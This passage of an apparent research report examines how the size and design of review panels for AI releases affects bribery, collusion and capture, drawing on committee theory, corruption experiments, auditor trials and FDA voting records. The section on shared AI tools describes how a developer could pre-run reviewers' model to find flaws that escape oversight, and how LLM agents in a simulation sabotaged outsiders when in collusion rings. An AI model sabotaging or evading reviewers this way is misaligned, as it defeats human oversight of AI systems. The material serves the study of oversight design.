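| 9 | 5% | $14,000 |

If a thorough investigation takes $30,000 worth of a member's time, all five members of the smaller panel have a reason to investigate. On the panel of nine, each member would rather leave it to the other eight, so at least some won't investigate.

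*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) finds that committee members gather too little information because everyone benefits from what any one of them learns. Ghosh and colleagues summarise three further results on how this problem affects the best committee size. Mukhopadhaya (2003) found that the best committee has a limited size when information has a fixed cost. Martinelli (2006) found that larger committees can still do better if members can gather a little information at a very small cost. Koriyama and Szentes (2009) found that even when there is a best size, exceeding it does little harm.

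AI evaluation seems closer to the case where members must do a fixed amount of work before they learn anything useful, because a reviewer first has to gain access to the model and build tests. Paying members for each completed test would help more than paying them to attend meetings, since they might otherwise leave the testing to others.

Name-Correa and Yildirim reach an extreme version of this result under unanimity. In an extension of their model, members decide in turn whether to pay to investigate, and only the last one does. The others vote to approve, which leaves the decision to the one informed member. The passive members still protect the panel, because the developer doesn't know who is informed and has to spread its bribes over everyone. But the panel has to be larger. In the example with an average corruptibility of 25, it needs 25 members, compared with five if they all knew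 the facts. If investigating costs too much, nobody does it, and all the members approve for a negligible bribe, whatever the panel's size.

The protection also disappears if the developer can identify the informed member. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers leaves a record of every test she runs, and an embedded evaluator has to ask staff for help. The developer could then bribe only the informed member, so the panel of 25 would be as easy to capture as a single reviewer. The passive members that Name-Correa and Yildirim describe would protect an AI panel only if reviewers could run tests without the developer knowing who ran them.

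### Strategic voting under unanimity

When members can misread the evidence, requiring unanimity can lead to more bad approvals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show this in *Convicting the Innocent* for criminal juries, where a conviction needs every vote. Like the paired reviewers in Felgenhauer and Grüner's model, a juror may set aside her own doubts because her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, but the others may be setting aside their doubts for the same reason.

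The same logic applies to a release that needs unanimous approval. Suppose half of all releases are safe, each member's reading is right 80% of the time, and members consider approving an unsafe release as bad as blocking a safe one. Under majority rule, each member does best to vote according to her reading. Under unanimity, a member with an unfavourable reading approves anyway 56% of the time on a panel of five and 75% of the time on a panel of nine.

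| Rule and behaviour | Panel size | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 5 | 6% | 6% |
| Majority | 9 | 2% | 2% |
| Unanimity, members follow their readings | 5 | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, members follow their readings | 9 | under 0.001% | 87% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 5 | 11% | 37% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 9 | 13% | 37% |

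When members vote strategically under a unanimity rule, enlarging the panel from five to nine slightly raises the share of unsafe releases it approves. This is a serious objection to unanimity, which looked better in earlier models because it makes bribery expensive. Persico adds that a rule requiring a large majority can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

Members who talk to one another can avoid much of this problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the jury model to allow communication or mistrials. Under fairly general conditions, jurors can then do best by voting sincerely, and when they do, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. An AI panel could discuss the evidence before it votes and treat a split vote as a reason for further testing instead of a final refusal. But discussion also gives a captured member a chance to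 mislead the others.

It is also uncertain how far real people follow the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that many members of laboratory juries voted to convict against their own information under unanimity, as the theory predicts, but the juries' verdicts matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

### Opposed members and neutral members

Members with a stake in the outcome may work harder than neutral ones. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao, 2018) finds that under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. In its model, the best committee requires a unanimous vote. One member moderately favours one decision and casts the decisive vote, while all the others are strongly opposed to her and supply the information. On an AI panel, a committed critic of the developer could have more reason than a neutral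 expert to spend time looking for flaws.

Whether members with opposing views also make capture harder depends on the voting rule. Suppose a neutral member's approval costs $1 million, a critic's costs $4 million, and a supporter of the developer approves for free.

| Panel of five | Cost under majority rule | Cost under unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five neutral members | $3 million | $5 million |
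| Two supporters, two critics and one neutral member | $1 million | $9 million |

Under majority rule, the supporters' and critics' votes cancel out, so the developer only has to bribe the neutral member. Under unanimity, it has to win over both critics, but either critic can also block a safe release. On a reporting panel, a critic can be useful without a decisive vote.

### Reviewers who use the same AI model

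Reviewers who share no employer or funder may still use the same AI tool. A frontier model can produce far more test transcripts than a small panel can read, so reviewers have good reason to use another model to search them. If they all use the same one, they will all miss the problems it misses.

Suppose a tool flags a flaw 80% of the time, and each reviewer then recognises a flagged flaw half the time. If everyone uses the same tool, a panel of five finds the flaw 78% of the time and a panel of nine 80%. If each reviewer uses a different tool with independent errors, the figures are 92% and 99%.

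Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes.

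In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Five of them counted as about two, and no number of similar models could count as more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

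Human annotators did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 from ten labels per question. But the answers counted as correct were the majority view of human annotators, and many of the questions were ambiguous. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether human experts would be more independent when looking for flaws in an AI system.

Newer models are more accurate but not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a group of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority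 vote was right 91.5% of the time, however, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number measures independent information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Other tests suggest the problem isn't limited to one kind of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote often rejected its answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models share errors even with specialised decision models.

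A shared tool may also be biased towards the model under review. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A panel that uses a developer's older model to grade its newer one could therefore be too lenient.

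A developer could exploit a shared tool on purpose. If it knows which model the reviewers use, it can run the same model on its own transcripts before the review and learn which flaws will go unnoticed. It could then get those flaws past a panel of nine without bribing anyone. Reviewers can make this harder by keeping their choice of tools secret and by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves, including ones no tool has flagged.

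## Laboratory experiments and simulations

Many governments and companies try to prevent corruption by requiring at least two people to approve a decision, a rule called the four-eyes principle. If each official takes a bribe half the time, two who decide independently will both take it only a quarter of the time. Experiments, most of them with students, suggest that this arithmetic holds when the officials can't talk to each other, and that much or all of the benefit disappears when they can.

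### One official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the rule with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In the basic version, one participant plays a firm and another an official, and the two deal with each other for ten rounds. Each round has up to three steps:

1. The firm offers a bribe of up to 60 cents, and the experimenter triples it.
2. The official rejects the bribe or keeps it.
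3. If she keeps it, she decides whether to do the firm a favour. The favour costs her 20 cents, earns the firm 80 cents and costs outsiders €1.20.

The outsiders were other participants or, in two of the eight sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders. The firm can't take its bribe back, so an official who thinks only of the current round will keep the money and do nothing. An official who hopes for more bribes later may do the favour anyway.

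In other sessions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Any disagreement after that meant no favour was granted, so each official could veto it.

| Officials | Average bribe offered | Dealings that ended in a favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 16 cents | 25% |
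| Two, each paid the full tripled bribe | 18 cents | 47% |
| Two, sharing one tripled bribe | 21 cents | 42% |

Adding a second official with a veto nearly doubled the rate of corruption. If two officials had each been willing 25% of the time and had decided independently, both would have agreed to only about 6% of favours. Making the two officials share a single bribe reduced corruption by five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

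Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at making money over ten rounds. They did more favours than lone officials in return for bribes above 25 cents and slightly fewer for small ones, which gave the firm a reason to pay more. Officials argued for some strategy to earn more from the firm in 56% of the 132 messages they exchanged, and mentioned the harm to others in only 12%. When two officials disagreed at first, the firm still got its favour in 73% of cases if each official received a full bribe and in 53% if they shared one, although the veto should have blocked the favour every time.

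A lone official who did no favour may still have pocketed the bribe, so the experiment doesn't measure only honesty. Part of the pairs' success in corruption came from keeping a profitable relationship going. A developer that pays only after a panel approves its release doesn't have to trust the reviewers to keep their side of the deal, so a second reviewer might help it less than the second official helped these firms. The study also included only 28 pairs of officials, and its participants earned about €14 on average and had no careers at stake.

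### When officials can't talk

*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) used a simpler game. Two officials received a bribe only if both accepted it, in which case the firm automatically got what it wanted. The 177 participants played five rounds in changing groups. Only some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

| | No chat | Chat |
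| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both rejected | 25% | 38% |

Talking barely changed how willing each official was to accept, but it made their choices more likely to match. When the two officials didn't talk, both accepted exactly as often as two independent officials would. After they talked, their choices had a correlation of almost 0.6, so two officials counted as about 1.3 by the formula for the effective number of members. They still made their final choices separately, which suggests that a private ballot after a discussion doesn't restore independence.

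These figures are rough. The experiment was a student's seminar project, the participants received snacks instead of money, and the "harm to society" was a blank sheet of paper that the experimenter tore up for each successful bribe. The statistical test also treated every decision as independent, although the same people made several decisions. The result is most useful as a possible explanation for why larger experiments disagree.

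*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt, both when offering bribes and when taking them. According to Horten, each group had three members, who could talk to each other and had to agree on one decision. The replication data, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, cover 504 students.

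By contrast, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people to agree before offering a bribe. This had no effect when the game was played once but reduced bribes when it was repeated. The two bribers could not communicate, as Horten points out. They were also offering the bribe rather than receiving it, so the experiment is more relevant to requiring two of a developer's executives to approve a payment than to adding a second reviewer.

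Members of AI panels usually need to talk to each other, and embedded evaluators who share an office could hardly avoid it. A panel could still collect each member's written assessment before the first meeting and publish it later. A member persuaded by a colleague would then have to explain why she changed her mind.

None of these bribery experiments compares two officials with five or nine. *Are four heads better than two?* varied team size in a game that players win by anticipating one another's guesses. Teams of four did better than pairs and individuals, while pairs did no better than individuals. If corrupt groups succeed because they reason better about how to profit, a larger group might reason even better. But nobody in that game faced a bribe, and a larger group also has more members who might object.

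### Groups that share a penalty

In *The Tragedy of Corruption*, Chen, Jiang and Villeval (2015) varied the number of officials who face bribes by using groups of 10 or 20 participants, half of them officials and half firms. Each official dealt with one firm for 30 rounds and could accept a bribe and grant a permission that harmed the other firms. If the share of officials taking bribes passed a threshold, all the officials, including the honest ones, risked losing most of their earnings from that round. The risk was 20% in some groups and 60% in others.

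Corruption, measured as the share of officials who accepted a bribe and granted the permission, was lowest (31%) in the small groups with the higher risk and highest (47%) in the large groups with the lower risk. Group size mattered mainly when the risk was 60%. In a small group, each official's choice is more likely to take the group past the threshold, and officials may find it easier to coordinate.

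This effect differs from the one in a vote because no official needed a colleague's consent. It matters for rules that punish a whole panel, such as dismissing every member when some take bribes. Each member of a larger panel may feel less responsible for bringing about the penalty, so the threat could become less of a deterrent as the panel grows. Even in the small groups, the threat didn't prevent corruption. Honest officials became rarer over time, and both firms and officials earned less than they would have without corruption.

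### Buying votes

Direct tests of Dal Bó's offer, which pays members only when their votes are decisive, are hard to find, but experimenters have tested Groseclose and Snyder's theory that a buyer who faces a rival will bribe more members than it needs. Schneider (2018), in an early version of *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, reports that lobbies did buy these oversized majorities, and that their choices changed with budgets and legislators' preferences broadly as predicted. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in a later version, found that most of the results held when the lobbies moved at the same time, but that the model predicted them less accurately.

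These results support the idea that buyers respond to the threat of a rival. They don't show how a scientist would respond to a developer's hint about future work, or whether she would believe that her vote no longer mattered because the developer had approached everyone else.

Maaser and Stratmann (2019, *Moral Cost in Weighted Committee Decisions*) ran an experiment on committees whose members had unequal voting power and could profit from an immoral decision. In their theory, members with less influence free-ride more often, presumably by voting morally and hoping that others will secure the money. The results reported in their draft are consistent with this prediction.

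This free-riding could make a larger panel harder to bribe. Suppose a member values the harm to her conscience or reputation from voting for a bad release at $50,000. She gets her bribe only if the panel approves the release, and she doesn't otherwise care about the outcome. If she treats her colleagues' votes as coin tosses, her vote decides the outcome 37.5% of the time on a panel of five, so she needs a bribe of at least $133,000. On a panel of nine, her vote is less likely to decide the outcome, so she needs $183,000. Dilution therefore raises a member's price when the developer pays for the decision and the vote itself troubles her, although it lowers her price when the developer pays for her vote.

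Committees can also let a corrupt member decide by deferring to her. In *Corruption in Committees* (Morton and Tyran, 2014), three members choose between two options, one of which is correct. One member is an expert with better information than the other two, but she may secretly be corrupt, in which case she always votes for one option. The others know how likely this is and can vote or abstain. The table shows how often the committee would be right under each approach, calculated from the accuracy levels in the experiment.

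| Chance that the expert is corrupt | Expert 83% accurate, others 79%: others abstain | Same committee: all vote | Expert 90% accurate, others 65%: others abstain | Same committee: all vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 83% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| 35% | 71% | 86% | 76% | 77% |

Deferring makes sense when the expert knows much more than the others and is probably honest. In earlier experiments that Morton and Tyran describe, less informed members abstained about half the time even when voting would have helped. They abstained less when the expert might be corrupt. When the risk of corruption was low, the extra votes improved the committees' decisions overall, but when it was high, they didn't make up for the damage corrupt experts did.

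An AI panel may face the same problem if one member has run all the tests. Adding four members will protect it only if they form their own views.

Information about other people's choices can also help or hurt. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2013), in *The Dark Side of the Vote*, studied majority votes in which some voters were biased. According to MS2Discovery's notice of a lecture on the experiment, telling voters which choices were popular helped when a minority was biased and hurt when a majority was. In theory, telling them which choices had succeeded elsewhere should have corrected the bias, but it didn't. A panel that learns how other panels voted could therefore become more reliable or repeat a captured majority's mistake.

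### Simulated collusion rings

Conferences that review scientific papers run thousands of small panels at once, and organisers have found rings of reviewers who favour one another's work. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates machine-learning conferences in which computer agents act as both authors and reviewers. Four reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the best 27% in each field. Ring members give allies' papers the top score. An audit checks 1% of dishonest reviews and bans anyone it catches from submitting for two rounds.

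With one collusion ring in a field of 100 reviewers, each member gained more as the ring grew, up to about 35 members. At that size, each member had 84% more papers accepted than without collusion. A ring of 10 lowered the total quality of accepted papers by only 0.5%, but a ring of 50 lowered it by 15% and a ring of 90 by 41%. When small rings had to compete with bigger ones, members of rings of up to five ended up worse off than if nobody had colluded.

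Li and colleagues also let agents choose their own allies and capped how many each could have. In a field of 100 reviewers without sabotage, the caps had these effects:

| Most allies allowed | Allies per agent | Loss of quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 34 | 16% |
| No cap | about 50 | 35% |

The simulation enforces its cap on secret friendships perfectly, but in practice nobody can count them. Organisers of AI panels could instead limit something they can observe, such as how often the same two people serve together.

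They could also draw reviewers from a larger pool. Suppose four experts are secretly allied with a developer, and a lottery chooses the panel. If the pool has 40 experts, the chance that at least one ally gets a seat is 43% on a panel of five and 66% on a panel of nine. With 400 experts, the chances fall to 5% and 9%. A larger panel is more likely to include an ally, who could tell the developer which colleagues have doubts, but it is less likely to have a majority of allies. With 40 experts, the chance of a majority is 0.4% on a panel of five and zero on a panel of nine, where four allies would be one vote short.

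Letting reviewers choose their cases cancels the benefit of a large pool. If each of the four allies has a 10% chance of getting a seat by volunteering, at least one succeeds 34% of the time, however many other experts there are. In a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion when assignment was random, and 71% when organisers granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally's paper.

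The simulation also varied the number of reviewers per paper, its closest equivalent to panel size. When reviewers could request papers, cutting the number from four to two raised a five-member ring's success rate from 30% to 46%. An ally who gives a 10 instead of a 5 raises the average of four scores by 1.25 points, but the average of two by 2.5. Dropping the highest and lowest scores removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50. But adding reviewers didn't help once reviewers could also mark down rivals' papers.

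Li and colleagues matched the honest version of their simulated conference to real acceptance rates and disagreement between reviewers. They had no comparable data on collusion, so their assumptions determine much of the result. The simulated agents are modelled as trying to get papers accepted, with no regard for conscience or reputation, and members of a collusion ring always keep their bargains. The simulation also differs from AI panels, whose members don't usually submit their own models for review, although they may compete with one another for contracts.

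The choice of agent can reverse a result. Li and colleagues ran some of their simulated conferences with language models making the decisions. With a fixed limit on submissions, allowing sabotage raised the quality of accepted papers by about 8% when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played the agents, but lowered it with the numerical agents. Both DeepSeek and a Qwen model sabotaged outsiders more often when they belonged to a ring, at 75% of opportunities versus 12% for DeepSeek and 30% versus 13% for Qwen. Because the two models differed so much, it is risky to treat either as a stand-in for human reviewers.

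### Simulated markets for auditors

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) modelled AI auditing more directly. In its model, a government requires AI companies to use private regulators and pays those regulators for each company they oversee. A regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. The model is evolutionary, meaning that regulators and companies copy whatever earns others the most over time.

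The government can pay regulators in two ways. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except those the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million per company, the government pays $2 million, and companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator. If the payment is a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour, catches nobody and loses $1 million. A regulator that does no testing also catches nobody but loses nothing, so regulators stop testing and companies stop being careful. With vigilant payments, which a regulator receives unless the government discovers that it failed, a good regulator makes $1 million. If the government discovers 80% of failures, a regulator that does no testing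 makes $400,000 on average, so good testing is more profitable. If the government discovers fewer than half, not testing is more profitable.

This complicates the advice to reward auditors for bad news. The reward can match a bribe once an auditor has found a flaw, but it may not pay her to keep checking companies that behave well because she checks them. A government could combine a steady fee with a reward for reporting an attempted bribe. Bova and colleagues also warn that generous payments can slow companies down when the risks are low.

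The model has no bribes and doesn't vary panel size. It contains 50 regulators, but a company deals with only one, so they form a market rather than a panel. The result also depends on companies being able to see how thorough their regulator is. If they couldn't, some would misjudge it and get caught, which would make bounties more profitable.

Other simulations use language models as auditors and have a second model argue for a verdict of compliance, which can sometimes change the auditor's verdict. This is very weak evidence about human panels, because a model has no licence or career to lose and its answer may change with the wording of the instructions. These simulations are more relevant to a panel that lets a language model draft its verdicts.

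## Trials, voting records and scandals from real review bodies

No known field trial has randomly assigned panel sizes and measured capture. The best trial of outside reviewers kept one auditor per company and changed who chose and paid the auditor. Voting records are weaker evidence because members' financial ties weren't randomly assigned, but they cover hundreds of decisions by real experts. Scandals show the harm some votes caused, but only in cases that came to light.

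### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Until the trial, each factory chose its own auditor and paid her. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They split 473 factories at random into two groups, left one group under the old system and made four changes for the other:

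1. A lottery matched auditors to factories.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. They tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Factories cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones cut them most. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

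A rough calculation shows how many extra auditors might achieve the same thing under the old rules. If every violation auditors reported was real, they reported about 12% of the violations (7 out of 59). Suppose each extra auditor also has a 12% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, and one report is enough to expose it. Five auditors would then expose 47% of violations, and nine would expose 68%. An auditor who gives 80% fewer false passes would expose 82% on her own, and matching her would take 14 auditors under the old rules. The estimate of 14 is optimistic, because auditors who all depend on the same factory for their fees are unlikely to act independently.

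We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory in the second group got all four. An engineer can also check whether an auditor lied by measuring the dust from a chimney again, but AI reviews often can't be checked this way. If an AI evaluator reports that she found no dangerous behaviour, a second evaluator who finds some may simply have thought of a better test.

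The same four researchers published another experiment from Gujarat in 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled how often government inspectors visited some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often. The researchers' explanation is that inspectors already used their own judgement to visit the worst polluters, so many of the random visits went to factories where an inspection could achieve little. Together, the two experiments suggest that who pays a reviewer and where she looks can matter more than how much reviewing is done, although more visits aren't the same as more members on a panel.

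Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. A government could do the same for AI audits by collecting fees from developers and drawing auditors at random from an approved list. The shortage of qualified auditors would limit how much random assignment could achieve.

### Drug advisers with company ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The committees vote in public, but the agency makes the final decision. Many members have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them, and the FDA lets some of these members vote.

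Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. A typical meeting had nine committee members and four other voting experts. At 73% of meetings, at least one of them declared a financial conflict of interest. The FDA excluded members from meetings in only 1% of cases.

Lurie and colleagues took 76 meetings with a clear vote on a particular drug and recounted the votes without the members with ties to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin usually became less favourable to the drug, but the result never changed. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, repeated the analysis with more years and added vaccine and device committees.

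| | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings with a usable vote | 76 | 172 |
| Margin less favourable without tied members | 31 | 91 |
| Margin more favourable without tied members | 8 | 36 |
| Margin unchanged | 4 | 12 |
| Result changed | 0 | 7 |

Of the seven changed results, four became tied votes and two had originally been tied. Only one went from approval to refusal. In that case, in May 2007, a committee voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for certain children aged one to four. For the recount to reverse that result, at least four of the nine favourable votes must have come from members with conflicts of interest.

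The result changed in seven of the 139 recounts (5%), but 65 of those votes were unanimous, and removing voters can't reverse a unanimous result. Among the other 74, removing the members with company ties changed the result 9% of the time. The 9% figure is a better guide to divided votes, which are the ones where a company has most reason to seek an extra vote.

These recounts don't measure the whole effect of tied members on a committee. A respected consultant to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) may persuade colleagues who have no ties, and a recount that deletes her vote still counts theirs. But companies hire people who know the field, so some tied members may have had good scientific reasons for their votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that supporters of the FDA took the first study as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest policies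 were working. The study's result fits equally well with a screening system that lets in mild bias and committees large enough to outvote it.

### Which ties go with favourable votes

Lurie and colleagues found that, in contested votes, members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than colleagues without ties to support the sponsor's drug. Members with ties to the sponsor were, if anything, less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings could be used for that comparison. If members voted for whoever pays them, we would expect those with ties to the sponsor to favour the drug and those with ties to a competitor to oppose it.

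The FDA argued that these members were voting against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company might indicate a favourable attitude to the industry. Ackerley and colleagues, whose work the FDA funded, found the same pattern in a larger sample, but most of the differences could have been due to chance.

Pham-Kanter (2014) used much more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for those who sat on advisory boards only for the sponsor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not significantly more favourable than members with no ties.

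If a member with no ties has a 50% chance of supporting a drug, then by these numbers a member tied only to the sponsor has a 60% chance of supporting it, and one who also sits on the sponsor's advisory board has an 83% chance. The table shows the chance of a favourable majority when one member has such a tie and everyone votes independently.

| Panel size | One member tied to the sponsor | One member on its advisory board |
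| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 53.7% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| 13 | 52.2% | 57.5% |

A larger panel dilutes the influence of one member with ties to the sponsor, but it doesn't help if the number of such members grows in proportion. When three members of a panel of 15 sit on the sponsor's advisory board, the same share as one member on a panel of five, the chance of a favourable majority is 71%. For AI panels, this is a reason to limit the share of members with ties to the developer instead of relying on the others to outvote them.

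An AI evaluator with contracts from three competing developers may have less to lose from offending any one of them than an evaluator with only one client, much as rival bids raise the price of a vote in some models of vote buying. But Pham-Kanter's data can't rule out that companies compete to hire the best experts, who would have voted independently anyway. She told Relias Media that simply counting financial ties would exclude "some good along with the bad".

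Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave a gap in a panel's expertise. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug. No cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. But seven of the 16 committees they studied kept their conflict rates to 20% or less, so the FDA could probably have found more experts without conflicts for the others.

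### The painkiller vote of 2005

The best-known case in which members with industry ties may have decided the result involved a very large panel. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers about three painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, after evidence that drugs of this type could damage the heart. Ten of the advisers had recently worked for the makers of these drugs or of a similar one. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* reports how the votes on Bextra and Vioxx would have gone without those ten, and California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* gives the actual vote counts.

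| Drug | Votes to allow it on the market | Votes against | For and against without the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bextra | 17 | 13 | 8 to 12 |
| Vioxx | 17 | 15 | 8 to 14 |

The ten tied advisers cast 28 of their 30 votes in favour of the drugs, or 93%. The other advisers cast 37 of 66 in favour, or 56%. Celebrex passed by 31 votes to 1, so it would still have passed easily if the tied advisers had voted like the others.

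Neither recount in the previous table includes this meeting. Lurie and colleagues covered an earlier period, and both studies included only meetings that each concerned a single product, whereas the FDA classed this one as a discussion of a general issue. The finding that "no result changed" is less reassuring without the most famous close vote, though the omission doesn't make their analysis wrong.

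The panel's size gave little protection because nearly a third of its members had ties and the others were split. For a sponsor, the ties may have been worth far more than they cost. Ackerley and colleagues found that 83% of the consulting arrangements they recorded were worth $10,000 or less. These payments were mostly for ordinary consulting and weren't bribes for votes, but they show how small a financial tie can be relative to the value of a drug.

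Despite the vote on Bextra, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it two months later, and Vioxx never returned to the market. If a company captures a panel that only advises, the agency receiving the advice can still protect the public by rejecting it, provided the agency itself remains independent.

### Influence that the vote count misses

A company can also affect what a committee hears. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions when sponsors flew members of the public to meetings to speak. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of research published up to November 2024, found mixed evidence that members' ties affect their votes. The review found more consistent evidence on public speakers. Those with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Adding voting members doesn't counter this influence, because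 all of them hear the same speakers.

Indirect ties are harder to spot. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers the members who speak for patients and consumers on FDA drug committees. At 38% of the 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the organisation received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected votes, though they note that one representative could decide a close vote.

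Friendships, past jobs and similar relationships can also make a member look partial even if she has no disqualifying financial interest. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) recounted votes without members who had such relationships. Excluding them reversed no result but turned one into a tie.

The size of an FDA panel also depends on whom the agency invites. The two committees that discuss opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, but the FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each of their 17 most recent meetings up to May 2025, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. Members missed those meetings because of a conflict 15 times, and the FDA let seven others take part despite an apparent lack of impartiality. The agency had still not published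 its rules for such decisions more than 13 years after a law required it to. If officials can add temporary members before each vote, outsiders need to know how those members are chosen.

An agency can also decide without consulting a panel. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021 but consulted them less often over time. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side that favoured approval. It seldom called the advisers back before approving a drug they had voted against. A company facing a difficult panel may therefore do better to focus on influencing the agency, and enlarging the panel won't prevent that.

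### Seats on the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council provides some evidence on how the price of a vote changes with the vote's importance. The council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten others that serve for two years and can't be re-elected immediately. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto. Because most of the ten rotating seats go to countries that receive foreign aid, researchers can compare the aid a country receives during its term with the aid it receives before and after.

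Kuziemko and Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rises by 59% when it joins the UN Security Council, and UN aid by 8%. A typical developing country received about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years when the council dealt with major events, which they identified from its coverage in the *New York Times*, these increases rose to $45 million and $8 million. The extra aid began around the time a country was elected to the council and disappeared when it left.

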